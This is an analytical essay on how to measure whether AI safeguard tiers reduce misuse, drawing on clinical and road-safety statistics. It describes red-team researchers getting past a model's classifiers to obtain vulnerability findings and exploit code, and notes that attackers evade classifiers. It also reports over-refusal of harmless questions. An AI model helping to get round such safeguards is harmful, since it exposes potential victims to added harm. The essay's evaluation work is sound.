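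For AI misuse, this is a reason to compare cases that would come to light however closely the developer was watching, such as breaches that victims report. There are few such cases, though, and victims rarely know which model the attacker used. Another approach is to draw a random sample of conversations from each model and run the same detector on both samples. The developer must have retained data from both models, and the samples must be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a million conversations contain about ten cases, too few to distinguish a halving of misuse from chance.

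### Fallback and the model that gets the blame

Fallback from one model to another makes it unclear which model a detected case of misuse should be attributed to. After one of Anthropic's apps passes a flagged Fable request to Opus, the rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Opus has its own safeguards, which may also block the request.

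In an example with invented numbers, 100 attackers start on Fable and 100 start on Opus. Fable's classifiers flag 95 of the first group, and Opus's safeguards stop 60% of the attackers who reach it.

| | Get help from Fable | Get help from Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers who start on Fable | 5 | 38 |
| 100 attackers who start on Opus | 0 | 40 |

If the developer assigns each success to the model that answered, Fable has 5 and Opus has 78. If it assigns each success to the model the attacker first chose, Fable has 43 and Opus has 40. For the same set of successes, Fable looks far safer than Opus under the first rule and slightly worse under the second.

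Statisticians face a similar choice when patients in a clinical trial switch treatments partway through. They usually analyse each patient in the originally assigned group, because patients who switch differ from those who don't. The same reasoning favours counting by the model an attacker first chose. But the 38 attackers who fell back to Opus got help from a weaker model, so the 43 successes are not equivalent to 43 successes with Fable's full abilities. Records should therefore include both the model that received the request and the model that answered it.

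Fable may therefore be absent from the cyber cases in Anthropic's September threat report because attackers never tried it, or because its classifiers passed their requests to Opus.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, logged the switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Developers who use Fable through the API get a refusal by default instead of a fallback. The same attempt can therefore end as a blocked request to Fable through the API and as a conversation with Opus in the app.

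Counting fallbacks would not measure misuse either, because most of them probably involve innocent people. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade site, reports Anthropic's figure that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions trigger a fallback. At 5%, 50,000 of every million sessions would trigger one. If one session in a thousand were malicious and the classifiers caught all of them, only 1,000 of those 50,000, or 2%, would be misuse. The classifiers also check web pages and files that the model reads, so they can flag a session in which the user asked nothing suspicious.

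The number of flags also changes whenever Anthropic changes what its classifiers flag. Anthropic acknowledged that its new cyber classifier of June 2026 flagged more harmless coding requests than the one it replaced. In August, it said it had changed the biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it. A chart that counted flags as attempts would show cyber attempts rising and biology attempts falling over the summer, even if attackers did nothing differently.

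### Accounts, conversations, tokens or days

Dividing a count of cases by exposure gives a rate, and which model looks worse can depend on how exposure is measured. For example, the higher-tier model might be newer and have fewer users, but they might use it for longer tasks.

| | Higher-tier model | Lower-tier model | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 30 | 60 | Lower |
| Accounts | 200,000 | 600,000 | |
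| Cases per 100,000 accounts | 15 | 10 | Higher |
| Conversations | 10 million | 15 million | |
| Cases per million conversations | 3 | 4 | Lower |
| Tokens | 600 billion | 300 billion | |
| Cases per 10 billion tokens | 0.5 | 2 | Lower |
| Days on sale | 100 | 300 | |
| Cases per 100 days | 30 | 20 | Higher |

All four rates are correct, but they measure different things. Cases per day come closest to what a government wants to know, which is how much harm a release leads to, but they depend heavily on the model's popularity. Cases per account estimate the chance that a new customer is an attacker, but only if each account represents roughly one person. Among attackers, this is often not true. One account in the September threat report was a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while the dating-app studio ran many throwaway accounts.

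Bans further distort account counts because banned users can return under new identities. The operator of the chikungunya platform did so within days of losing its accounts. If a developer catches such a person every week and the person returns each time, ten weeks of misuse produce ten banned accounts, but on a model where detection takes ten weeks, the same misuse produces only one. Faster detection again makes the better-monitored model look worse, this time because one attacker is counted many times.

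Tokens, the fragments of text that models process and developers bill for, measure the volume of work. Long automated tasks dominate the total, so a model that is popular for coding can have a low misuse rate per token because it writes a lot of ordinary code. Billing records don't give a consistent total either. Anthropic charges for biology requests that Fable's classifiers block before any answer begins, but not for cyber requests blocked at the same point. When a request falls back to Opus, Opus's answer appears as a separate charge.

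Safeguards can also change the denominator of the misuse rate. Suppose strict filters drive away a quarter of the higher-tier model's legitimate customers, so that its accounts fall from 200,000 to 150,000. Its misuse rate rises from 15 to 20 cases per 100,000 accounts, although the number of attackers hasn't changed.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. This produced 13,873 observations. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's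 contribution and the actual or potential impact.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that attackers are using AI for riskier work, especially once inside a victim's network, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Better detection could account for the entire increase in the share of medium- or higher-risk accounts. In the first half, there was about one such account for every two low-risk ones (odds of 0.50). In the second half, the odds were 1.28, or about 2.5 times as high. The shares would have changed in the same way if the true mix of attackers had stayed the same but a riskier account's chance of entering the data set, relative to a low-risk one's, had become 2.5 times as high. That would be a large change in detection, but not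 an absurd one for a company that was building tools to catch its most dangerous users.

The techniques changed too. Attackers' use of AI to look for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. This fits the researchers' interpretation, but a detector that had become better at finding intruders would produce the same pattern. Investigators were probably not just writing fuller summaries, because the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year.

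Anthropic also released more capable models during the year. Since the score includes the model's contribution, the same attacker making the same requests could have scored higher in the second half. That increase would reflect a real rise in danger, but it would not be evidence that more dangerous people had begun misusing the models.

These figures are not misuse rates. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, and Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to map their techniques. Calculating a rate would require the total numbers of bans, undetected accounts and customers. The data also count every case equally, regardless of severity. The state-sponsored group behind the November 2025 spying campaign scored the maximum of 100 and broke into government targets in several countries, but it counts as one entry, as does a beginner who asked for simple malware.

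The sample also contains only people who chose Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic’s first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use open models or other companies' systems to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If stricter safeguards push such people away, the remaining accounts look less dangerous even if total harm has not fallen.

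The main obstacle to comparing tiers is that the study groups accounts by interface (the chat app, Claude Code and the API) rather than by model. It finds no significant difference in risk between the interfaces. No developer appears to have published regular figures on misuse outcomes by model for 2025 or 2026.

### Harm involving a model and harm it added

Even if a developer solved all these problems and knew every case of misuse on each model, it would still have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to the model. A criminal who uses Claude to write a phishing email might have written a nearly identical one without it. The harm that *involved* the model is everything the victims lost, while the harm the model *added* is that loss minus what they would have lost if the criminal had used the next best tool.

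Two models with equal counts of involved harm can differ greatly in added harm. For example, a lower-tier model and a higher-tier model might each be used in 20 successful attacks. If the attackers would have succeeded with other tools in 18 of the attacks that used the lower-tier model, but in only 5 of those that used the higher-tier one, then the lower-tier model added 2 successful attacks and the higher-tier model added 15.

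Anthropic uses added harm in its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. It first assesses capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0. Otherwise, the rating also depends on how widely the jailbreak works, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how hard it is to find.

Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that was disclosed in December 2021. If the model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a model does the same thing today, the jailbreak scores 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

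A similar question came up in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. It also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By this account, Fable's safeguards failed, but the failure added almost no danger. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and finding a flaw may be easier when the testers already know where it is. Still, the test is the right kind of evidence, because it compares Fable with what an attacker could have used instead.

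Added harm depends on what other tools can do, so it can fall without any improvement in safeguards. If public scanners and rival models get better, fewer jailbreaks of an unchanged model will count as severe. The safeguards can also change as other tools improve. Anthropic aims to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and to allow it to find the rest. As those models improve, requests that are blocked today could become acceptable, and the number of blocks would drop.

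Added harm also has to be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the model. It can also be misleadingly small when several models are interchangeable. Suppose three companies offer weakly protected models that will write the same malware, and an attacker uses one of them. Removing any one model would change nothing, because the attacker could use another. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its model added no harm, even though removing all three might have prevented the attack.

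## Matched comparisons between models and between versions of one model

Matching lets an analyst compare safeguard tiers without comparing a dangerous model with a harmless one. The analyst selects models that are alike in everything that matters except their safeguards, compares their misuse, and excludes the rest. This works well in medicine when there are enough similar patients. AI developers have few models and assign them to tiers by how dangerous they are, so similar models are rarely in different tiers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 come closest to a perfect pair because they are the same model with different safeguards, but they have very different users.

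### How matching works

The analyst starts by listing the confounders. For AI models, there are at least five:

- Dangerous capability without safeguards, which is the main one.
- Release date. Newer models tend to be in higher tiers, and they face different attackers from those of a year earlier.
- Price. The most capable models usually cost more, which keeps some attackers away.
- User base. A developer may protect a model for the general public differently from one that it sells only to businesses, and the public includes more scammers.
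- Openness of weights. A developer can't run classifiers on a model that people download to their own computers, where they can also train away its refusals.

The next step is to pair models that match on these factors but belong to different tiers. The table shows seven invented models, all with closed weights and equal use. The capability score comes from tests without safeguards, and the last column gives successful misuse per million conversations.

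| Model | Tier | Capability | Released | Price | Main users | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Higher | 80 | March | High | Programmers | 3 |
| B | Higher | 78 | April | Low | Public | 6 |
| C | Higher | 95 | June | High | Programmers | 18 |
| D | Lower | 79 | March | High | Programmers | 9 |
| E | Lower | 77 | April | Low | Public | 12 |
| F | Lower | 40 | January | Low | Public | 1 |
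| G | Lower | 45 | February | Low | Public | 2 |

The higher-tier models average 9 cases and the lower-tier models average 6, so the higher tier looks worse, with 1.5 times as many cases. But A matches D and B matches E, and in each pair the higher-tier model has 6 fewer cases. Across the matched pairs, the higher-tier models average 4.5 cases and the lower-tier models average 10.5, a ratio of 0.43, so the higher tier now appears to prevent more than half of the misuse.

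The comparison excludes models C, F and G because they have no match. The estimate therefore applies only to models with a capability score of about 80. We can't use it to judge whether the safeguards work on C, the model a regulator would worry about most.

Exact matches become harder to find as the number of factors grows. Five factors with three levels each give 243 combinations, and a developer has perhaps a dozen models. Statisticians often combine the factors into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a case with those characteristics gets the treatment, and then match or weight cases by that score. Estimating it reliably takes hundreds or thousands of cases, so the method is more useful to hospitals than to AI developers.

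The analyst should leave mediators, such as the number of attempts, out of the matching.

### Trauma centres

Trauma centres, which specialise in severe injuries, present the same problem as safeguard tiers because ambulances take the worst cases to them. In American College of Surgeons figures for 363,470 patients, the death rate was 8.2% at Level I centres, the highest level, and 6.9% at Level II centres. Patients at Level I centres had more severe injuries, so the raw rates don't show which hospitals are better.

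MacKenzie, Rivara, Jurkovich and colleagues (2006) tried to remove this confounding in *A national evaluation of the effect of trauma-center care on mortality*. They compared patients aged 18 to 84 with moderate to severe injuries at 18 hospitals with a Level I trauma centre and 51 hospitals without any trauma centre, across 14 American states. According to the University of Washington, where some of the researchers worked, the study included 5,190 patients and adjusted for factors including injury severity, age and existing illnesses.

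The researchers used propensity scores to give some patients more weight than others, instead of matching them in pairs, until the two groups resembled each other on the measured factors. Weighting serves the same purpose as matching and discards fewer cases.

After this adjustment, 7.6% of patients died in hospital at the trauma centres and 9.5% at the other hospitals, a risk ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.98). Within a year of the injury, 10.4% and 13.8% had died, a ratio of 0.75 (0.60 to 0.95). If the adjustment is right, trauma centres save about one more life per 29 patients over a year. The benefit seemed mostly confined to patients with more severe injuries.

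A later study, Nguyen and Sanghavi's *Comparison of survival outcomes among older adults with major trauma* (2023), used insurance claims from 2012 to 2017 to compare 132,225 older Americans treated at Level 1 trauma centres with 71,990 treated at hospitals of similar size that were not trauma centres. Before adjustment, the death rate within 30 days was 4.0 percentage points higher at the trauma centres. Adjustment reduced the gap to 2.2 points, so differences between the patients explained nearly half of the original gap.

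MacKenzie and colleagues found that trauma centres save lives, while Nguyen and Sanghavi found more deaths there. Age accounts for some of the disagreement, since MacKenzie and colleagues found no clear benefit for older adults either. They also left out patients who died within 30 minutes of arrival, when a good trauma team might make the most difference. The remaining 2.2 points could be a real harm of trauma centres for older patients, or it could be confounding by blood pressure or other vital signs, which claims data don't record.

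Some evidence points to confounding. For patients who came by ambulance, Nguyen and Sanghavi could also adjust for the distance travelled, the type of ambulance and the pickup location. These adjustments reduced the gap from 5.9 points to 1.5, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.0. This group was much smaller, and the interval includes the main estimate of 2.2, so the result doesn't prove that estimate wrong. But it shows that adjusting for a few more facts about how patients got to a hospital can matter even in a study with hundreds of thousands of patients.

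Nguyen and Sanghavi used overlap weights, so their estimate also describes a different mix of patients. If p is a patient's estimated probability of going to the trauma centre, patients who went there get a weight of 1 − p and those who went elsewhere get a weight of p. Patients who could easily have gone to either hospital therefore count most. Before weighting, 3.6% of the trauma-centre patients and 0.8% of the others had injuries in the most severe band. After weighting, both figures were 1.3%.

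Focusing on borderline patients makes the comparison fairer, but if MacKenzie and colleagues are right about severe injuries, it gives little weight to the patients most likely to benefit from a trauma centre. A study of borderline AI models could likewise find that strict safeguards make little difference near a threshold, even if they matter a great deal for the most capable models.

Matching can also shrink an apparent advantage. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015), a study of the methods behind Medicare's public hospital ratings, compared hospitals that treat few patients with hospitals that treat many. The death rates were 28.3% at the low-volume hospitals and 12.4% at the high-volume ones. Among patients at high-volume hospitals who resembled the low-volume hospitals' patients, the rate was 19.8%. Matching reduced the gap from 15.9 percentage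 points to 8.5 because the low-volume hospitals had sicker patients. Similarly, an AI tier with mostly harmless users would look better than it should in an unmatched comparison.

### The lack of overlap between tiers

All these hospital studies rely on overlap, the condition that comparable cases exist in both groups. Formally, for every combination of characteristics X in the study, the probability of treatment must lie strictly between zero and one:

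```
0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1
```

Hospitals meet this condition for most patients, because where someone goes depends partly on traffic, distance and the ambulance crew's judgement. Anthropic's rule for assigning models leaves much less to chance. Any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 gets ASL-3, so the probability p of getting ASL-3 is 1 for those models. If every weaker model goes into ASL-2, p is 0 for the others. The overlap weight is then 1 − p = 0 for the higher-tier models and p = 0 for the lower-tier models, which leaves no models to compare.

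Collecting more data about the same models doesn't remove the confounding, because even a million more conversations with Opus 4 would include none with an equally capable model under ASL-2. A regression model can still produce an estimate by extrapolating from weak ASL-2 models to strong ones, but that estimate depends on an assumption about how harm grows with capability, which nobody knows.

The best pair to compare within Anthropic's original scheme is probably Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Their scores in the bioweapon planning trial were close enough for the margins of error to overlap, yet Anthropic put them in different safeguard tiers. But the comparison has only one model on each side of the threshold, and the two differ in general ability as well as in tier. Comparing cases across a threshold is sound when there are many of them, because chance then decides which side a borderline case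 falls on. The ASL-3 classifiers also target a harm that is too rare to measure by counting cases.

Pairing models from different developers restores some overlap in capability between tiers. One company might put a model into its higher tier while a rival with an equally capable model does not, because the rival has a different threshold, tests differently or accepts more risk. But the two companies also have different customers, ban different things and look for misuse in different ways. Suppose the stricter company's safeguards halve successful misuse, but it detects 60% of cases while its rival detects 20%. It would then record 1.5 times as much successful misuse as its rival (0.5 × 3), and the difference in detection would make the better-protected model look worse.

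Open weights make this problem worse. The developer of an open model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. The developer's record of misuse may be empty even if the model has no working safeguards, so an analyst should not pair an open model with a closed one.

A harm that the safeguards don't target can help check a match between developers. Filters against bioweapons shouldn't affect romance scams, so if one company records three times as many scams as the other for the same amount of use, something other than the filters is responsible. If the same company records 1.5 times as much biological misuse, the analyst could divide 1.5 by 3 to recover the true ratio of 0.5. This works only if the companies' users and monitoring differ by the same factor for both harms. It fails if one company monitors biological misuse especially closely, as a higher tier requires.

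### Capability scores with safeguards switched on

A match also depends on measuring each model's capability without safeguards, but outsiders usually test the public version, whose safeguards change the score.

The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5. One tester, Vals AI, used Anthropic's optional fallback, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable refused. With this fallback, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable ranked 94th.

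Neither number measures what Fable can do without safeguards. The higher score includes 37.6 points that Opus 4.8 earned in Fable's place, or about 40% of the correct answers. The lower score counts a blocked question as one the model couldn't answer.

If an analyst matched on Fable's lower capability score, the one measured with safeguards on, Fable would be paired with a much weaker model. If the two models then had equal rates of misuse, the analyst would conclude that Fable's safeguards have no effect, when they would have brought a very dangerous model down to the level of a weak one. The score with safeguards on is partly a result of the tier, so matching on it removes some of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

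This error is easy to miss because broad averages hardly change. Vals' overall index for Fable was 75.14% with the fallback model and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. But Vals reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, the areas where its hazard matters most. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Its published score combines results from both models.

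Comparing models only on the questions that weren't blocked is also unreliable. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed without help, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the classifiers had removed tasks that looked like biology or cybersecurity, so these similar scores are a poor guide to what either model could do for an attacker in those fields.

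Safeguards appear to affect scores even between two versions of the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported by TechSpot. The two have identical weights, so the 5.1-point gap must come from the safeguards or from chance variation between runs. Fable 5 scored 42%, so the gap is more than a third as large as the 13.8-point gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

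Matching models on their results in tests run without safeguards is better. Anthropic runs such tests and specifies which version of the model it used for each, but outsiders could not check the results for Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly. An analyst matching two companies' models on dangerous capability therefore has to trust both companies' figures, which may come from different tests.

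### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out together in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, dated 1 September, says that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the earlier pair, have the same weights. Mythos relaxes some of Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users.

Two versions of one model with different safeguards are much more closely matched than any two separate models. Both would be equally dangerous without safeguards, so nobody has to estimate that danger for each one, which solves the overlap problem for capability. They also have the same developer and release date, and Anthropic can apply the same definition of misuse to both.

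However, comparing Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.1 measures only the effect of the additional protections, mainly the classifiers. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse misuse, and the comparison leaves out the benefit of those refusals because both versions have the same training. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests for coding and computer use about as often as other recent Claude models.

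Those additional protections are also hard to define. The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but its section on testing says the model has none. The second description presumably refers to the dangerous domains or to the version under test. At launch, vetted scientists could get relaxed biology safeguards, while Anthropic promised relaxed cyber safeguards through its verification programme "in the near future". Fable 5.1 also lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the difference in safeguards may be smaller between the 5.1 versions than between the original pair. An analyst should not pool the two pairs as if that difference were the same in both.

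A more serious problem is that anyone could use Fable, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5. If few people misuse Mythos 5, the reason may be that Anthropic chose its users well.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 100,000 members of the public are attackers, and vetting keeps out 99% of them. Each attacker makes one attempt, which succeeds 2% of the time on Fable and 40% of the time on Mythos.

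| | Fable, open to all | Mythos, vetted users only | Mythos, if open to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per 100,000 users | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Share who succeed | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| Harms per 100,000 users | 2 | 0.4 | 40 |

Fable looks five times as dangerous as Mythos, although its safeguards prevent 95% of the harm. The comparison is wrong by a factor of 100 because vetting reduces the share of attackers by that factor. Even if vetting kept out only 95% of attackers, the two versions would have equal rates of harm and the safeguards would appear to do nothing.

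The number of Mythos users also matters. With 1,000 vetted users, the expected number of harms in this example is 0.004, so a clean record is almost certain. If vetting kept out no attackers, the expected number would still be only 0.4, with a 67% chance of seeing none. A clean record for a small group of users is therefore weak evidence even that the vetting works.

An analyst could try to match users as well as models. Some organisations probably use both versions, and others that use Fable would pass Anthropic's vetting if they applied. Comparing their use of Fable with similar organisations' use of Mythos would be fair, but it would estimate the effect of safeguards among trustworthy users, who hardly misuse either version. We mostly want to know the effect among the general public, who have no direct access to Mythos and so can't be matched across the two versions.

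Vetted users' access can still lead to harm, because criminals can steal their credentials or bribe their staff. One breach could cause more harm than many attempts on Fable, since the attacker would meet fewer safeguards. Vetting reduces the number of attackers, but those who get past it may be unusually skilled, and averaging over users hides this.

Access to Mythos 5.1 is restricted, but the model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes. Anthropic offers it to all Claude Enterprise customers. Most of these customers can't put arbitrary questions to Mythos, so their scans add a lot of use with little opportunity for misuse. Suppose there are 10,000 direct sessions with Mythos, 990,000 automated scans and one case of misuse, which occurs in a direct session. The misuse rate is 100 per million direct sessions but only 1 per million overall.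 A fair comparison with Fable would count only the direct sessions.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Only a small group gets the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, and other users get a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Low misuse among the people with full access would have the same two explanations as it does for Mythos. Anthropic gives its two versions different names, but if OpenAI reports all misuse under the name Astra, outsiders can't tell which safeguards an attacker faced.

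The Fable and Mythos pair is more useful for measuring how the safeguards affect legitimate users. The 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench is one estimate of how much performance ordinary coders lose. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes another effect from launch week, when the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model, although Anthropic soon fixed this. Legitimate users ask both versions the same kinds of questions, so vetting confounds this comparison much less than it confounds comparisons of misuse. The identical weights also make the pair ideal for controlled tests, in which researchers give both versions the same attacks, so differences between real users don't affect the results.

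### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Even a good match leaves out factors that nobody measured, such as how skilled the attackers are. Analysts can't adjust for these factors, but they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong one would have to be to explain away the result. The E-value is one of the most common tools for this.

Suppose a matched comparison finds half as much harm under the higher tier, a risk ratio of 0.5. Let a be how many times more common a hidden factor is in one tier than in the other, and let b be how many times more harm occurs when the factor is present. The most that this factor can distort the risk ratio is:

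```
largest distortion = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)
```

To explain away a ratio of 0.5, the factor would have to produce a twofold distortion. If a and b are equal, then a² / (2a − 1) = 2, and solving this for a gives the E-value:

```
E = R + √(R × (R − 1)),   where R = 1 / 0.5 = 2
E = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4
```

To explain the whole result, a hidden factor would need an association of about 3.4 with both the tier and the harm. For example, determined attackers might be 3.4 times as common on the lower-tier models and cause 3.4 times as much harm as casual ones. A factor with weaker associations could explain only part of the result.

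The factor's associations with tier and with harm don't have to be equally strong. If the factor is 10 times as common in one tier, it only needs to multiply harm by 2.25 to explain the result. If it occurs almost exclusively in one tier, a doubling of harm is enough. Developers assign tiers and grant access by strict rules, so some factors separate the groups almost completely. An analyst who assumes that 3.4 means both associations must be strong will overestimate how secure the result is.

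Nguyen and Sanghavi used the E-value to defend their result on trauma centres. They calculated that, to explain the result away, a hidden factor would need associations of at least 1.85 with both the type of hospital and death within 30 days. Patients in the most severe injury band were 1.59 times as likely to die as those in the mildest band of major injuries, so the researchers thought a strong enough hidden factor was unlikely. Comparing the hypothetical factor with a real one is a sensible way to use the E-value. But among ambulance patients, the gap between hospital types shrank and lost statistical significance after adjustment for the journey, so the researchers may have been too confident.

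Strong associations are common in comparisons of AI tiers. The models in Anthropic's September threat report that were on sale throughout the reporting period had about 4.2 times as many days of public availability as Fable. An analyst can correct for availability because the dates are public, but there is no reason to expect hidden factors, such as attackers' skill or their interest in a particular model, to be much weaker. An E-value of 3.4 might be reassuring in a hospital study, where doctors have measured the main causes of death, but much less so here.

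A large E-value doesn't show that a comparison is free of confounding, because the formula uses only the observed ratio, and confounding can make that ratio large. In the invented example of Fable and Mythos, Fable had five times as much harm per user only because vetting made attackers 100 times rarer on Mythos. The E-value for a ratio of 5 is still about 9.5, which seems to make it very unlikely that a hidden factor explains the result.

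The E-value also does not account for chance. Suppose the ratio of 0.5 comes from 10 cases on one model and 20 on another, with equal use. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 1.07, so chance could explain the difference without a real effect or a hidden factor. With 100 and 200 cases, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.64. Applying the E-value formula to 0.64, the limit closer to 1, gives about 2.5, a more cautious figure than the 3.4 calculated from the ratio itself.

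The E-value also does not account for errors other than confounding. If a developer finds twice as large a share of the misuse on its lower-tier model as on its higher-tier model, the recorded ratio will be 0.5 even if the true rates are equal. Displacement can also create the whole difference. If each model would have had 15 cases under the same safeguards, but the higher tier's protections push 5 attackers onto the lower-tier model, the counts become 10 and 20. The ratio is then 0.5 and the E-value is 3.4, even though the safeguards have not prevented any misuse.

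## Before-and-after comparisons within one model

Matching is hard because models rarely differ only in their safeguards. A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem by counting misuse of one model in the months before and after its safeguards change. The weights stay the same, so the model's capabilities do too, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.

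The missing number is the harm that the old safeguards would have allowed in the later period. The design uses the earlier period in its place:

```
harm after − harm before
    =   ( harm after − harm after under the old safeguards )
      + ( harm after under the old safeguards − harm before )
```

The middle line is the safeguard effect. The bottom line is drift, meaning the change that would have happened anyway.

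### What changes while the model stays the same

Drift can hide a real effect completely. Suppose successful misuse of a model grows 10% a month, with 100, 110 and 121 cases in the three months before a change in safeguards. Under the old safeguards, the next three months would bring about 133, 146 and 161 cases. The new safeguards stop a quarter of them, which leaves 100, 110 and 121. Because these counts match those from before the change, the new safeguards appear to have no effect, although they prevented about 110 cases.

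Attackers cause some of this drift. They share jailbreaks and build software around a model, which can make it more dangerous over time even if its weights stay fixed. They also adapt to new safeguards. Suppose a new classifier cuts monthly cases from 100 to 40 in its first month, but cases climb back to 80 by the fourth month as people find ways around it. The estimated reduction is 60% if the analyst uses the first month and 20% if they use the fourth. A short window leaves less time for drift, but a long one gives a better estimate of the safeguard's lasting effect, which is what a regulator wants to know.

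The users may change as well, for example when a price cut brings in the general public. A rival may release a model with weaker safeguards and draw attackers away, making the new safeguards look more effective than they are. Detection can improve, which may be why the mix of accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse became riskier over a year. Developers also often change several safeguards at once, especially after an embarrassing incident, so a before-and-after comparison can at best estimate their combined effect.

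### Safeguards that follow a bad spell

Developers are also more likely to tighten safeguards after a bad month. If a model averages 20 independent serious cases a month, about one month in nine will have 26 or more by chance alone. Suppose the developer tightens the safeguards after each such month, and the changes have no effect. The months that trigger a change will average about 28 cases and the months that follow will average 20, so the new safeguards will seem to cut misuse by more than a quarter.

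If a developer adds safeguards after a spike in misuse, cases will tend to fall even if the safeguards do nothing, because the spike was probably partly chance. This effect, regression to the mean, is worse for rare harms, whose counts vary more relative to their average. For example, if a model averages 2 cases of misuse a month and its developer adds safeguards after a month with 5 or more, useless safeguards would appear to cut misuse by 63% on average.

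Road-safety researchers have studied this problem closely because British authorities put speed cameras where many people had recently been hurt. Transport Scotland warns that the usual comparison takes its "before" figure from the same three years of collisions that led to the decision to install the camera. It also notes that fatal and serious collisions in Scotland fell by about 4% a year between 2001 and 2011. At that rate, a three-year period would have about 12% fewer of these collisions than the previous three years, even without cameras.

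*The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed an evaluation of more than 4,000 British camera sites. For 216 urban sites, the evaluators had enough data to estimate the reduction in collisions with and without correcting for regression to the mean. Both estimates allow for the national trend.

| Type of camera and collision | Reduction before correction | Reduction after correction |
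|---|---|---|
| Fixed, fatal or serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile, fatal or serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |
| Fixed, all with injuries | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Mobile, all with injuries | 26.0% | 19.4% |

The correction matters most for fatal and serious collisions, as we would expect, since they are rarer. At the mobile sites, 48.4 of these collisions occurred for every 100 expected. If the correction is right, the cameras reduced them by only 17.6%, which means about 59 would have occurred without any cameras. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the end of a run of bad luck.

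The correction uses a method called Empirical Bayes, which replaces the count at a site with a weighted average of that count and the average for similar sites:

```
corrected count = w × average of similar sites + (1 − w) × count at this site
w = m / (m + v)
```

Here m is the average of similar sites, and v is the variance of their true long-run averages. If those long-run averages are close together, v is small and an unusually high count is probably luck, so the method gives it little weight. Suppose similar AI models average 20 cases a month and v is also 20, so w is 0.5. A model with 28 cases then has a corrected count of 24. If it has 18 cases after a change in safeguards, the estimated cut is 25%, instead of the 36% calculated from the uncorrected count.

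Correcting for regression to the mean requires an average for similar sites, and it is hard to decide which sites are similar. The evaluators used ordinary roads in six counties that matched the camera sites in traffic, length and number of minor junctions. But the authorities had also chosen the camera sites for their history of speed-related collisions, so these sites were probably more dangerous than ordinary roads even in an average year. Allsop therefore thinks the correction was too large. He adds that the 216 sites were not representative, since two thirds of the fixed ones were in Staffordshire, where the results were unusually poor. Using several kinds of evidence, he judged that cameras cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by 35–40% at fixed urban sites and by 15–30% at mobile urban ones.

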